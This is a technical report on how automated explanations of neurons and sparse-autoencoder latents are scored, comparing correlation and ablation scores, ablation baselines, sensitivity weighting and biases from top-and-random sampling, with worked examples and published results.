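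A neuron that matters can cause the same problem if it does not fire in the sample. Suppose the "stop" neuron has a mean activation of 0.2 over a large body of text, but a researcher scores its explanation on 100 tokens that don't include "don't stop". Mean ablation then causes a total squared error of $100 \cdot 0.2^2 = 4$. If the sample contains one "bus stop" and the calibrated prediction there is 5, that prediction adds a squared error of 25, and the score is $1 - 25/4 = -5.25$.

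A small denominator can produce very negative scores and scores that change sharply when the researcher draws a new sample. Reporting the denominator next to each score shows readers which scores are affected. Researchers can also leave out neurons whose denominator is below a threshold, or sum the numerators and denominators over many neurons before dividing. With either method, the average then mainly describes the neurons that have a large effect.

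### Compensation by other components

When a component is ablated, the rest of the network may partly make up for the loss, an effect called self-repair. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) ablated an attention head, a part of the network that moves information between tokens, and measured how this changed the direct effect of each neuron in the final layer. A neuron's direct effect is its own contribution to the output. It hardly changed for roughly 60% of the neurons and changed to some degree for the rest.

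In most of the models, the neurons that compensated most had a negative direct effect before the head was ablated, meaning that they normally work against the network's prediction. After the ablation they opposed it less, which restored part of the output.

Compensation makes a neuron look less important than its contribution suggests, and it can distort the ablation score in either direction. In the "stop" example, suppose that other components undo half of the change from mean ablation but none of the smaller changes from the simulated activations. The denominator falls from 196 to 98, and the score falls from 0.49 to −0.02, even though the explanation and predictions are the same. If the compensation halved both changes, the score would stay at 0.49.

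A gap between a component's direct contribution to the output and the effect of ablating it suggests that the rest of the network is compensating. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study of self-repair, measures both quantities for whole layers. The evidence from attention heads may not fully apply to single neurons, because one neuron usually contributes much less than a head and so leaves less to compensate for.

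### Values the network never normally produces

The "stop" neuron only outputs 0 or 10, but the calibrated prediction is 5, a value the later layers never received during training. They might respond half as strongly as they would to 10, as the worked example assumes, or they might respond as they would to 0 or to 10.

Suppose the later layers respond only to whether the activation is above a threshold. If the threshold is 6, a prediction of 5 has the same effect as 0, and the output is wrong on the two tokens where the neuron fires. If the threshold is 4, a prediction of 5 has the same effect as 10, and the output is wrong on the other two "stop" tokens. Mean ablation also makes the output wrong on two tokens. The score is 0 in both cases instead of 0.49, because predicting a middle value no longer helps.

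*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two ways that replacing an activation can harm the output: deletion, which is the loss of information about the input, and spoofing, which is the insertion of wrong information. The wrong information can lead the network to treat the input as a different input, or it can conflict with information from the other components and produce a state that never arose in training.

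Unusual states are hard to avoid altogether. Li and Janson point out that the value of a neuron usually follows almost entirely from the values of the others in its layer. Nearly any replacement therefore creates a combination of values that has never occurred in the network, even if the inserted value is common for that neuron. They do not consider every such combination a problem, because the later layers may respond to the inserted value exactly as they would to the real one.

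The exploratory post *Do we need sparsity afterall?* contains some evidence on how regularly a network responds to changes in a neuron. It estimates the effect of changing an activation by multiplying the change by the slope of the output at that point. The estimate works well for picking out influential neurons but is too high for larger changes, which the post attributes to normalisation (rescaling a layer's values) and to interactions in later layers. Researchers can test how regular the response is directly by inserting a range of values for one neuron and plotting the change in output. A sudden jump in the plot would show that the size of an activation error is a poor guide to its effect on the output.

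### The choice of baseline

Mean ablation is one possible baseline. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0, and resample ablation uses the neuron's activation from a different input chosen at random. Li and Janson propose optimal ablation, which uses whichever constant changes the output least on average. They find this constant by gradient descent, starting from the mean.

For the explanation "the word 'stop'", the baselines give the following scores under the assumptions of the worked example.

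| Baseline | Inserted value | Total squared error | Ablation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.2 | 196 | 0.49 |
| Zero | 0 | 200 | 0.50 |
| Resampled | 0 or 10 | 392 on average | 0.74 |
| Optimal | 0.2 | 196 | 0.49 |

Resampling gives a much higher score because the randomly drawn activation is sometimes 10 on a token where the neuron does not fire. This makes the baseline worse, while the explanation's predictions stay the same.

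This example doesn't show the problem with zero ablation because the neuron is usually at 0. For a neuron with an activation of 20 on two tokens and 10 on the other 98, zero ablation causes a total squared error of 10,600, while inserting the mean causes one of 196. With zero ablation as the baseline, predicting the mean everywhere would therefore score 0.98, even though it gives no information about when the neuron fires. Mean ablation avoids this because predicting the mean always scores 0.

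Experiments on real networks also show large differences between baselines. Li and Janson ablated attention heads and whole layers of neurons in GPT-2 small, using sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, optimal ablation changed the output by 33.0% as much as mean ablation, 17.7% as much as resampling and 11.1% as much as zero ablation. They argue that any change beyond that caused by optimal ablation is spoofing, because the optimal constant carries no more information about the input than the other baselines do.

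If the same ratio held for a single neuron, predictions that cause 30% as much change as mean ablation would score 0.70 against the mean but only $1 - 0.30/0.33 = 0.09$ against the best constant. However, a head or a layer outputs many numbers, so a search has far more room to find a harmless constant for it than for one neuron. Optimal ablation also does not remove spoofing completely, as Li and Janson acknowledge, because some components may have no neutral value.

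The least damaging baseline depends on the network. In *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama ablated randomly chosen neurons in the attention layers of four models. They compared zero ablation, mean ablation, resampling and "peak ablation", which inserts the neuron's most common activation. When half of the neurons in these layers were ablated, the accuracy of the language model Mistral 7B at predicting the next token fell from 60% to 51% with peak ablation, 50% with mean ablation, 48% with zero ablation and between 18% and 27% with resampling. In an image model, peak, mean and zero ablation were statistically indistinguishable.

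The resampled activations in this experiment came from random characters, random tokens and machine-generated text, which may explain part of the damage. The experiment also ablated a very large number of neurons at once. It is stronger evidence that the baseline can matter than of how much it matters for a single neuron.

*Understanding Neural Networks and Individual Neuron Importance via Information-Ordered Cumulative Ablation* (2018) supports the same conclusion for small image classifiers. In some of these networks, mean ablation sometimes did less harm in the first layer, while zero ablation usually did less harm in the second.

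The choice of baseline can change whether a component appears to have much effect. *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this*, a post on the forum LessWrong, studied an SAE latent in Gemma-2-2B, a small language model from Google. Zero ablation of one attention head reduced the latent's activation by 57%, while mean ablation of the same head increased it by 7%. The discrepancy appeared with three separately trained autoencoders, but the exact percentages come from one run.

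The choice of baseline does not affect the ranking of explanations of the same neuron, because their scores all have the same denominator and the explanation with the smallest output change gets the highest score. Comparisons between neurons and averages over neurons can change, because a different baseline may double the denominator for one neuron and leave it the same for another. Scores from studies that use different baselines are therefore not comparable.

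### The cost in computation

Correlation scoring needs the simulator's predictions and one run of the subject model over a text, which gives the activations of all its neurons. Ablation scoring needs the same predictions and at least two extra runs for each neuron, one with the neuron's activations replaced by the predictions and one with them replaced by the mean activation. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so scoring them all would take at least 614,400 extra runs over the text.

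The computation before the neuron's layer is the same in every run, so researchers can save time by storing its results and rerunning only the later layers. They can also reuse the run with mean ablation when they compare several explanations of one neuron. Resampling takes more computation than mean ablation because it needs several random draws for a stable average. *The Hydra Effect* used 15 alternative prompts.

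Optimised calibration takes even more computation. Oikarinen and Weng's search took 100 passes over the validation images for each explanation, including the calculations to adjust the slope and intercept. In the second-to-last layer this took only a few seconds per neuron, because little of the network had to be rerun. For earlier layers they recommend the closed formula. They reported correlation scores for five image models, but ablation scores for only one layer of ResNet-50.

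## When the two scores agree and when they part

Correlation scoring and ablation scoring use the same simulated activations, but only the ablation score depends on how much each prediction error changes the subject model's output. If errors of the same size have about the same effect everywhere, the ablation score is roughly the square of the correlation score. If errors of the same size have very different effects, the two scores can differ widely.

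Atkinson and Feucht describe ablation scoring as the gold standard in the 2023 study and report that Bills and colleagues found correlation to be a reasonable proxy for it. The derivation below, which is original to this report, gives conditions under which the proxy should work.

### Why the ablation score is roughly r squared

Let $P_k$ be the probability that the subject model gives to the next token $k$, and let $\delta_k$ be the change in that probability when a simulated activation replaces the real one. For small changes, the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the two outputs is approximately

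$$\text{JSD} \approx \frac18 \sum_k \frac{\delta_k^2}{P_k}$$

When two probabilities of 0.5 change to 0.6 and 0.4, this gives $(0.02 + 0.02)/8 = 0.005$, which agrees with the exact value to three decimal places.

Each $\delta_k$ is in turn roughly proportional to $e_i$, the error in the activation on token $i$. The divergence is therefore about $h_i e_i^2$, where $h_i$ measures the subject model's sensitivity at that token. An error can also change the predictions for later tokens, so $h_i$ includes those changes too. If errors on different tokens neither reinforce nor cancel each other's effects, the total change is the sum over tokens, and

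$$\text{ablation score} \approx 1 - \frac{\sum_i h_i e_i^2}{\sum_i h_i (a_i - \bar a)^2}$$

The denominator contains the errors from mean ablation, which inserts $\bar a$ everywhere.

Now suppose that sensitivity is unrelated to the squared errors in both sums. Each sum is then the average sensitivity times a sum of squared errors. The average sensitivity cancels, leaving a comparison of squared errors in the activations.

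Calibration determines how large those errors are. With the closed formula, the calibrated prediction is $\bar a + r(\sigma_a/\sigma_s)(s_i - \bar s)$, and its mean squared error is

$$\sigma_a^2 - 2r^2\sigma_a^2 + r^2\sigma_a^2 = (1 - r^2)\,\sigma_a^2$$

The mean squared error of mean ablation is the variance $\sigma_a^2$. Dividing one by the other gives

$$\text{ablation score} \approx 1 - (1 - r^2) = r^2$$

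In the "stop" example, the explanation "the word 'stop'" has a correlation score of 0.70 and, under equal sensitivity, an ablation score of 0.49, as the rule predicts.

Squaring makes weak explanations look much worse. A correlation of 0.5 becomes an ablation score of 0.25, and a correlation of 0.2 becomes 0.04. Oikarinen and Weng report that Bills and colleagues found most ablation scores to be very close to 0 on randomly drawn text. The explanations may have predicted the activations poorly overall, rather than predicting them well but missing the ones that mattered. The average correlation score in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL was only 0.147, even on a mix of strongly activating and random excerpts, which squares to about 0.02.

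### The rule for absolute changes in loss

Oikarinen and Weng's ablation score for image classifiers uses absolute changes in loss. For small errors, these changes grow in proportion to the error rather than its square. Under equal sensitivity, the score therefore compares the average absolute error of the predictions with that of mean ablation.

The relationship between these averages and $r$ depends on how the errors are distributed. Suppose that the prediction errors have the same distribution as the errors from mean ablation, except that they are all smaller by the same factor. That factor is the ratio of the standard deviations, $\sqrt{1-r^2}$, so

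$$\text{ablation score} \approx 1 - \sqrt{1 - r^2}$$

When $r$ is small, this is about $r^2/2$. Both rules therefore predict a quadratic curve at low correlations, but the score based on absolute loss is only half as high.

| Correlation score | Ablation score with JSD | Ablation score with absolute loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.005 |
| 0.2 | 0.04 | 0.02 |
| 0.4 | 0.16 | 0.08 |
| 0.7 | 0.49 | 0.29 |
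| 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.56 |
| 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.86 |

The rule for absolute loss is less reliable for neurons that rarely fire. In the "stop" example, the calibrated predictions are exactly right on most tokens, while mean ablation is slightly wrong on nearly all of them, so the two distributions of errors have different shapes. The absolute errors add up to 20 for the calibrated predictions and 39.2 for mean ablation, which gives a score of 0.49 instead of the predicted 0.29.

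### The evidence from ResNet-50

Oikarinen and Weng computed both scores for the neurons in the second-to-last layer of ResNet-50, using explanations from five methods. Three are earlier methods that focus on a neuron's strongest activations: Network Dissection, MILAN and CLIP-Dissect. The other two are Oikarinen and Weng's own and produce weighted lists of concepts, one using image labels and the other using SigLIP's estimates of what an image shows. When they plotted the two scores against each other, they saw what they call a "clear quadratic relationship" for all five methods, and they concluded that the correlation score predicts the ablation score.

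The next table compares their average scores with the rule for absolute loss. The derivation assumes calibration by the closed formula, so the scores calibrated that way give the fairer comparison.

| Method | Correlation score | Ablation score, closed formula | Ablation score, optimised calibration | Rule applied to average correlation | Rule adjusted for spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MILAN | 0.092 | 0.009 | 0.014 | 0.004 | 0.008 |
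| Network Dissection | 0.124 | 0.012 | 0.017 | 0.008 | 0.012 |
| CLIP-Dissect | 0.187 | 0.019 | 0.022 | 0.018 | 0.022 |
| Weighted concepts, labels | 0.292 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.044 | 0.048 |
| Weighted concepts, SigLIP | 0.377 | 0.060 | 0.073 | 0.074 | 0.079 |

Both scores rank the five methods in the same order, but for the two weakest methods, the measured ablation scores are well above what the rule gives for the average correlation.

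Much of that gap arises because applying the rule to the neurons' average correlation gives a lower result than applying it to each neuron and averaging the results. Suppose one neuron has a correlation score of 0 and another has 0.2. The rule gives them ablation scores of 0 and 0.020, which average 0.010, but it gives only 0.005 for their average correlation of 0.1. Because the rule's curve bends upwards, this always happens when the neurons' correlation scores differ.

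The last column roughly corrects for this. Oikarinen and Weng give an uncertainty of ±0.002 for each average correlation. If that is the standard error over the layer's 2,048 neurons, the correlation scores of individual neurons have a standard deviation of about 0.09. With that much spread, the rule's predictions are close to the measured scores for MILAN and Network Dissection but 18% to 45% too high for the other three methods. The errors of those three methods may be distributed differently from those of mean ablation, or may fall more often on images where the classifier is sensitive. The averages cannot distinguish these possibilities.

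For the two best methods, the optimised scores closely match the uncorrected rule, but this is probably a coincidence because that rule ignores both the spread and the optimisation. The choice of output measure clearly matters, because the rule for JSD would have predicted at least 0.142 for the best method, more than twice the measured 0.060.

The approximation should work unusually well at the layer these results come from, because after that layer ResNet-50 only averages each channel and applies one linear layer to score the classes. A neuron in an early layer of a language model affects the output through many more layers, so the same error can have very different effects in different contexts.

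Agreement between the scores also does not establish whether an explanation is right. Both scores depend on the same simulator, so a simulator that misreads an explanation can lower both.

### The same errors with unequal sensitivity

In the "stop" example, the neuron fires on two of the four "stop" tokens, and the calibrated predictions for "the word 'stop'" have a squared error of 25 on each of the four.

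Suppose that the subject model is ten times as sensitive on the two tokens where the neuron fires. Multiplying each squared error by the sensitivity gives the predictions a total of $10 \cdot 50 + 50 = 550$. Mean ablation has large errors on the same sensitive tokens, and its total is $10 \cdot 2 \cdot 9.8^2 + 98 \cdot 0.2^2 = 1{,}925$. The ablation score is

$$1 - \frac{550}{1{,}925} = 0.71$$

Now suppose that the model is ten times as sensitive on the other two "stop" tokens instead, where the neuron doesn't fire. The predictions again have a total of 550. Mean ablation inserts 0.2 on those tokens, which is almost correct, so its total is only 197. The ablation score is

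$$1 - \frac{550}{197} = -1.80$$

Both cases have the same activations and predictions, so both have a correlation score of 0.70. The ablation score differs because it weights the prediction errors by their consequences.

The weighting can also distinguish between two explanations with the same correlation score. The explanation "the word 'stop' after 'please don't'" covers only one of the two tokens on which the neuron fires. Calibration gives a prediction of 10 for that token and about 0.1 for every other token.

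| Tokens with tenfold sensitivity | "the word 'stop'" | "the word 'stop' after 'please don't'" |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| both tokens where the neuron fires | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| the other two "stop" tokens | −1.80 | 0.50 |
| only the "stop" after "please don't" | 0.69 | 0.91 |
| only the other "stop" after "don't" | 0.69 | 0.07 |

The broad explanation does badly when false alarms matter a lot, and the narrow one does badly when the firing it misses is important. When both tokens where the neuron fires are sensitive, the broad explanation does better, because two errors of 5 give a smaller total squared error than one error of almost 10.

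A single ratio summarises the effect of unequal sensitivity. Let $H_e$ be the average sensitivity with each token weighted by its squared prediction error, and $H_\mu$ the average with each token weighted by its squared error under mean ablation. Then

$$\text{ablation score} \approx 1 - \frac{H_e}{H_\mu}\,(1 - r^2)$$

If the ratio is 1, the ablation score is $r^2$. A ratio above 1 means the prediction errors fall on more sensitive tokens than the errors from mean ablation do, which lowers the score. At a correlation of 0.70, the ablation score becomes negative once the ratio exceeds 1.96. At a correlation of 0.99, the ratio would have to exceed 50. The better the predictions, the less the scores can differ, and perfect predictions score 1 on both.

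### Where unequal sensitivity comes from

A tenfold difference in sensitivity can arise from ordinary network behaviour. Suppose that only two next tokens are possible, with probabilities $P$ and $1-P$, and that the neuron shifts their log odds in proportion to its activation. The sensitivity is then proportional to $P(1-P)$, which is 0.25 when the two tokens are equally likely and 0.025 when one has a probability of about 97%. The same activation error therefore has ten times the effect when the tokens are equally likely.

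The phrase "don't stop" might appear in a familiar song lyric, where the model predicts the next word with near certainty, while many different words could follow "bus stop". False alarms on "bus stop" would then be the damaging errors. In other text, the word after "don't stop" might be harder to predict.

Sensitivity also depends on how later layers use the neuron. If they use its activation only when certain other neurons are active, an error has little effect when those other neurons are inactive.

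### Calibration that takes sensitivity into account

The scores of 0.71 and −1.80 are for calibration by the closed formula, which weights errors on all tokens equally. Oikarinen and Weng's optimised calibration, which maximises the ablation score, can take sensitivity into account.

When the tokens where the neuron fires are the sensitive ones, the best prediction for each "stop" is 9.1 instead of 5, and the ablation score rises from 0.71 to 0.91. When the other two "stop" tokens are the sensitive ones, the best prediction is 0.9, and the score rises from −1.80 to 0.08. In the second case, the optimisation avoids most of the damage by making the predictions almost constant, but a score of 0.08 still means that the explanation is of little use for preserving the output.

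With optimised calibration, the ablation score is close to the square of a correlation that weights each token in proportion to its sensitivity. In the two cases above, the squared weighted correlations are 0.89 and 0.08. The ablation score equals the squared weighted correlation if the baseline is the best constant instead of the mean and the changes in output are small.

This suggests a way to find out with less computation whether sensitivity matters for a neuron. A researcher can draw a next token at each position from the subject model's probabilities, then calculate how steeply the total log-probability of the drawn tokens changes with each activation. The square of that slope, averaged over several draws, is proportional to the sensitivity $h_i$. One backward calculation through the network gives the slopes for all neurons and tokens, so studying more neurons does not require more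 backward calculations. If the weighted correlation is close to the ordinary one, an ablation score is unlikely to change the assessment of the explanation. The estimate applies only to small changes, so researchers would still need to check some neurons with real ablations.

### Large changes in the output

The scores can also differ when sensitivity is equal but the neuron has a large effect. JSD has a maximum, so it cannot keep growing with the square of the error. Suppose an activation error of 10 shifts the probabilities of two next tokens from 0.5 each to 0.9 and 0.1. If an error of 5 shifts the log odds half as far, the probabilities become 0.75 and 0.25. The JSD is 0.102 for the larger error and 0.034 for the smaller one. The smaller error therefore has about a third of the larger one's JSD, but only a quarter of its squared error.

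If every token in the "stop" example responds in this way, the ablation score of "the word 'stop'" is 0.34 instead of 0.49, because halving an error reduces the change in output by less than the quadratic rule assumes. A gap between the ablation score and $r^2$ therefore does not by itself show that sensitivity is unequal. To separate the two causes, a researcher could move the activations only a tenth of the way towards the calibrated predictions in one run and a tenth of the way towards the mean in the other. This makes the changes in output small but keeps the relative sizes of the errors the same. If the gap disappears, the size of the changes caused it.

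### Language-model studies from 2025 and 2026

Few ablation scores for language models appear to have been published. Recent studies that use simulation, such as Liu and colleagues', mostly report correlations. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), a study of how design choices affect automated scores, also uses Pearson correlation as its simulation metric, with a version of Google's Gemini Flash as the simulator.

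*Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them* (Chen, 2026) gives a third example, a test of explanations of 49 SAE latents from GPT-2 small on ordinary web text. The average correlation score was 0.331 with Jev, a commercial model that gives probabilities for a fixed set of answers, and 0.194 with an open 8-billion-parameter model. With shuffled explanations, the averages fell to 0.013 and 0.019, so both simulators were using the text of the explanations. Under the conditions for the $r^2$ rule, the correct explanations would have average ablation scores of at least 0.11 and 0.04. Most of a latent's effect on the output would be missing even with the better simulator.

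Paulo and Belrose ran the closest thing to a recent ablation test in a language model. When they replaced a whole layer's activations with simulated ones, the model did about as badly as it did with zeros. They got similar results with a sparse autoencoder at the same layer and concluded that doing substantially better would require more detailed explanations.

Weak explanations alone could produce such a result, even if errors did not build up across neurons. Suppose the neurons' effects on the output add, and neither their activations nor their prediction errors are related across neurons. The score for the whole layer is then an average of the neurons' $r^2$ values, weighted toward neurons that affect the output more. If every neuron had a correlation score of 0.2, the layer would score only 0.04. For rarely active neurons, a baseline of zeros is also similar to a baseline of means. Related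 errors could lower the layer's score further, for example if the simulator misread the same sentence in the same way for many neurons.

Researchers could test the proxy directly in a current language model by computing both scores for a few hundred neurons in different layers and plotting each ablation score against $r^2$. Points far below the line would correspond to explanations whose errors may fall on sensitive tokens, which researchers could then examine individually.

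## Choosing the inputs to score on

Both scores depend on which text or images the researchers use. Random-only sampling draws inputs at random from the data, so they reflect what the neuron normally receives. But if the neuron rarely fires, a random sample of practical size will usually contain no inputs that make it fire.

### Neurons that rarely fire

Many units rarely fire. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* recorded 131,000 SAE latents per layer in Google's language model Gemma 2 9B over 10 million tokens. In an average layer, 30% of the latents fired at most 200 times and 15% never fired. On text closer to the autoencoder's training data, these shares fell to 15% and 1%, so a unit that never fires on one body of text may fire on another.

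Suppose a neuron fires in 0.1% of excerpts. The probability that a sample of ten random excerpts includes at least one where the neuron fires is $1 - 0.999^{10}$, or about 1%. In the other 99% of samples, the correlation score is undefined. A researcher would need about 3,000 random excerpts for a 95% chance of seeing the neuron fire at least once.

A sample with only one firing would still give a very noisy score. For example, the explanation "the word 'stop' after 'please don't'" covers half of a neuron's firing and has a correlation score of about 0.71 on a large body of text. On a sample with a single firing, it would score 1 if it covered that firing and about 0 if it did not.

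The researcher would need 10,000 excerpts to expect ten firings. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* puts the cost at $3,600 for an open 70-billion-parameter model to simulate 100 excerpts for each of 100,000 latents. At that rate, 10,000 excerpts would cost $3.60 per neuron, or about $1.1 million for all the neurons in GPT-2 XL.

Top-and-random sampling avoids this expense by mixing the neuron's most strongly activating excerpts with random ones. According to Huang and colleagues, the 2023 OpenAI study scored each explanation on five excerpts of each kind. The top excerpts guarantee that the neuron fires in the sample. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* says that the method reduces variance with little compute but introduces bias.

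### What top-and-random sampling hides

Huang and colleagues show how an explanation that is half wrong can get a perfect score. Their imaginary neuron fires only on "2000", and its explanation is "year 2000 and 2001". The five top excerpts all contain "2000", so the explanation looks correct on them. Only an excerpt with "2001" would reveal the mistake. If 0.1% of excerpts contain "2001", the probability that at least one of the five random excerpts does is

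$$1 - 0.999^5 \approx 0.5\%$$

In the other 99.5% of samples, a simulator that follows the explanation gets a correlation score of 1.

Even a sample that contains a counterexample gives too high a score. With five correct predictions and one false alarm, the precision in the sample is 0.83 and the correlation is about 0.91. If "2000" and "2001" were equally common in the full text, the correlation over the full text would be about 0.71. The precision in the sample would fall to 0.5 only if the random excerpts contained an average of one false alarm each.

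The calculation counts only the random excerpts, but top excerpts can contain counterexamples too. Text that mentions the year 2000 is more likely than other text to mention 2001. If one top excerpt in ten mentioned 2001, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of the five top excerpts contained a counterexample. The 0.5% figure is more realistic when the counterexamples come from unrelated text, such as "bus stop" for a neuron that fires on "don't stop".

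Top-and-random sampling can also hide the fact that an explanation is too narrow, because the top excerpts show only the neuron's strongest firing. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* describes a latent whose top excerpts are about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. An explainer given only those excerpts described the concept of a buffer, while one given examples of all strengths also mentioned "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. When a model used each explanation to pick out the excerpts on which the latent fires, its accuracy was 74% with the first and 93% with the second.

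The test revealed the difference because it included weaker activations. The narrow explanation would have looked fine if the test had used only the strongest excerpts. Instead, the study divided each latent's activations into ten groups by strength and took ten excerpts from each group.

### An audit of 300 high-scoring explanations

Huang and colleagues checked how much these problems matter in practice. They randomly chose 300 of the roughly 1,700 GPT-2 XL neurons whose explanations scored at least 0.8, and tested each explanation on two new sets of sentences.

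The researchers used the first set to measure precision. GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit the explanation and wrote a sentence containing each one, and the researchers recorded whether the neuron fired on each sentence. They used the second set to measure recall. They searched a large body of text for places where the neuron fired, and GPT-3.5 judged whether the explanation covered them. The researchers also checked the sentences by hand, found over 95% valid, and removed the incorrect and ambiguous ones.

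The average precision was 0.64, the average recall 0.50 and the average F1 0.56. Explanations paired with random neurons had an F1 of 0, so the real explanations contained information. But neurons often failed to fire on text that matched their explanations, and often fired on text that didn't. One neuron with the explanation "color-related words" fired in a sentence about "shades of violet and pink" but not in one about shades of magenta. It also fired in a sentence about a woman opening a bakery.

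By the square-root rule, a precision of 0.64 and a recall of 0.50 correspond to a correlation of about 0.57, well below 0.8. This comparison is only rough, because the audit gave rare words like "magenta" the same weight as common words like "red". An explanation that is right about the common words would score higher on ordinary text than in the audit.

The audit also counted any activation above zero as firing, which could have lowered the recall by including very weak activations. When Huang and colleagues fitted the cutoff to data instead, the average F1 rose only from 0.56 to 0.60, while the F1 of the random pairings rose from 0 to 0.29. The zero cutoff therefore does not account for most of the errors.

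Among the 300 neurons, the correlation between F1 and the original score was −0.1. But every neuron in the audit had an original score between 0.8 and 1, and a narrow range weakens any correlation. The result is therefore only weak evidence that the original score is useless for telling good explanations from bad ones. Suppose the correlation across all neurons were 0.6, and scores in the audit had a quarter of the spread of scores among all neurons. If the relationship is linear, the correlation within the audit would be only about 0.18.

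The observed value is lower still, so the narrow range probably does not fully explain it. F1 was measured on a limited number of sentences per neuron, and the resulting error would weaken the correlation further. With 300 neurons, a correlation of −0.1 is also less than two standard errors from zero. The audit is good evidence that a score above 0.8 does not guarantee an accurate explanation, and that differences between scores above 0.8 mean little. It included no neurons with low scores, so it does not establish whether a score of 0.8 is better than one of 0.2.

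### Two tests of 18 metrics

Oikarinen and colleagues tested their 18 metrics for the same problem, using labels instead of a simulator. In the missing-labels test, they imitated a narrow explanation by randomly removing about half of a concept's labels. In the extra-labels test, they imitated a broad explanation by adding random labels until the concept covered about twice as many inputs.

A metric passed if its score fell by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons in every version of the tests. One version used real neurons from image and language models in eight settings. The other used ideal neurons whose activations matched a concept exactly and whose firing rates ranged from high to very low.

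The table gives the percentage of neurons whose score fell, first for real neurons and then for ideal ones. The "inverse" metrics swap the roles of the neuron and the explanation.

| Metric | What it measures | Missing labels | Extra labels | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson correlation | linear agreement | 99 / 100 | 100 / 100 | pass |
| Cosine similarity | correlation without subtracting the means | 99 / 100 | 99 / 100 | pass |
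| AUPRC | precision averaged over levels of recall | 96 / 100 | 99 / 100 | pass |
| F1 | harmonic mean of precision and recall | 94 / 100 | 100 / 100 | pass |
| IoU | overlap of firing and coverage | 94 / 100 | 100 / 100 | pass |
| Inverse AUPRC | AUPRC with roles swapped | 99 / 100 | 96 / 89.5 | borderline |
| WPMI | how much likelier the concept is on top inputs | 96 / 100 | 59 / 100 | borderline |
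| Recall | share of firing that the explanation covers | 99 / 100 | 0 / 0 | fail |
| Balanced accuracy | accuracy averaged over firing and silent inputs | 99 / 100 | 54 / 60 | fail |
| AUC | how well labels separate firing from silent inputs | 95 / 100 | 59 / 60 | fail |
| Pearson, top-and-random | linear agreement on a biased sample | 88 / 100 | 60 / 44 | fail |
| Precision | share of covered inputs that make the neuron fire | 46 / 0 | 100 / 100 | fail |
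| Inverse balanced accuracy | accuracy averaged over covered and other inputs | 64 / 60 | 100 / 100 | fail |
| Inverse AUC | how well activations separate covered from other inputs | 53 / 60 | 100 / 100 | fail |
| MAD | mean activation on covered inputs minus mean on others | 60 / 60 | 99 / 100 | fail |
| Accuracy | share of inputs with the right label | 24 / 60 | 70 / 70 | fail |
| Spearman correlation | agreement in rank | 64 / 67 | 49 / 44 | fail |
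| Spearman, top-and-random | agreement in rank on a biased sample | 80 / 100 | 60 / 20 | fail |

Rare firing causes most of the failures. If a neuron fires on 10 of 10,000 inputs, doubling the number of positive labels adds 10 errors and lowers accuracy only from 1 to 0.999. For ideal neurons that fire on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall passed the extra-labels test.

Pearson correlation passes on the full data and fails with top-and-random sampling because the sample includes so few of the extra labels. Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 inputs from the 0.2% with the highest activations and another 25 at random. If an ideal neuron fires on exactly 0.2% of inputs, the extra labels cover another 0.2%, and the 25 random inputs include one with an extra label only about 5% of the time. The table below gives the average scores for this neuron.

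| Labels | Correlation on all inputs | Correlation on 25 top and 25 random inputs |
|---|---|---|
| correct | 1 | 1 |
| half removed | 0.71 | about 0.58 |
| doubled | 0.71 | about 0.998 |

When all inputs are used, the narrow and broad explanations get the same score. With top-and-random sampling, the narrow one scores lower than it should, and the broad one looks nearly perfect.

Random additions make an explanation too broad in an artificial way, so Oikarinen and colleagues repeated the test with real broader categories, such as "animal" for "dog". The results were essentially the same.

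They also compared the metrics on neurons with known concepts, such as the output neurons of an image classifier. They scored every neuron with every candidate concept and measured how consistently the correct pairs outranked the incorrect ones, on a scale where 1 is perfect and random guessing scores near 0. Pearson correlation had the highest average, 0.88. The top-and-random version averaged 0.66, and Spearman correlation averaged 0.09.

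Part of the gap between 0.88 and 0.66 may come from sample size, since the top-and-random version used only 50 inputs. A random-only sample of 50 would also miss nearly all the extra labels and most of a rare neuron's firing. The results therefore support using Pearson correlation on a large amount of data, but not on a small random sample.

### The bias toward recall

EleutherAI's claim that simulation scoring is biased toward recall is correct when researchers use top-and-random sampling, as they usually do. On the full data, the Pearson correlation has no such bias for neurons that rarely fire.

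Changing the metric without changing the inputs would not solve the problem. EleutherAI's detection score, in which a model judges whole excerpts, used 50 excerpts on which the latent fires and 20 random ones on which it does not. If 0.1% of excerpts contain a misleading "stop", 20 random excerpts have only a 2% chance of including at least one. EleutherAI acknowledges that this biases its scores toward recall. Researchers need to look for counterexamples deliberately, and they have tried several ways to do it.

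### Near-miss counterexamples

A near miss is an input that resembles the neuron's usual inputs but does not make it fire, such as "bus stop" for the "don't stop" neuron. EleutherAI proposes looking for an SAE latent's near misses in text that makes latents with similar decoder directions fire. A latent's decoder direction is the pattern it adds to the layer's activations when it fires, and latents with similar directions often fire on related inputs.

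Two similar latents may also fire on the same text, in which case the text is not a counterexample. EleutherAI had not fully dealt with this problem in 2024 and put its results for the method in an appendix. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* cites evidence that many current explanations cannot distinguish similar latents, so near misses should be a demanding test.

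A text search is enough to find inputs for an explanation that names particular words. If the explanation names the word "stop", for example, a researcher can find every "stop" in a body of text and check whether the neuron fires on it.

The score then depends on how many near misses the researcher includes. If the sample has five firings and five near misses, the explanation "the word 'stop'" has a correlation of about 0.71. With 45 near misses instead, the correlation drops to about 0.32. Researchers can use scores from such samples to rank explanations of the same neuron, but the scores estimate the correlation on ordinary text only if the near misses are weighted by how common they are.

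### Generated test sentences

A language model can write inputs that fit the explanation, as in the precision half of the audit by Huang and colleagues. This guarantees that the sample contains such inputs, even if they are rare in ordinary text. In their example, about half the generated sentences would contain "2001", which would make the mistake obvious.

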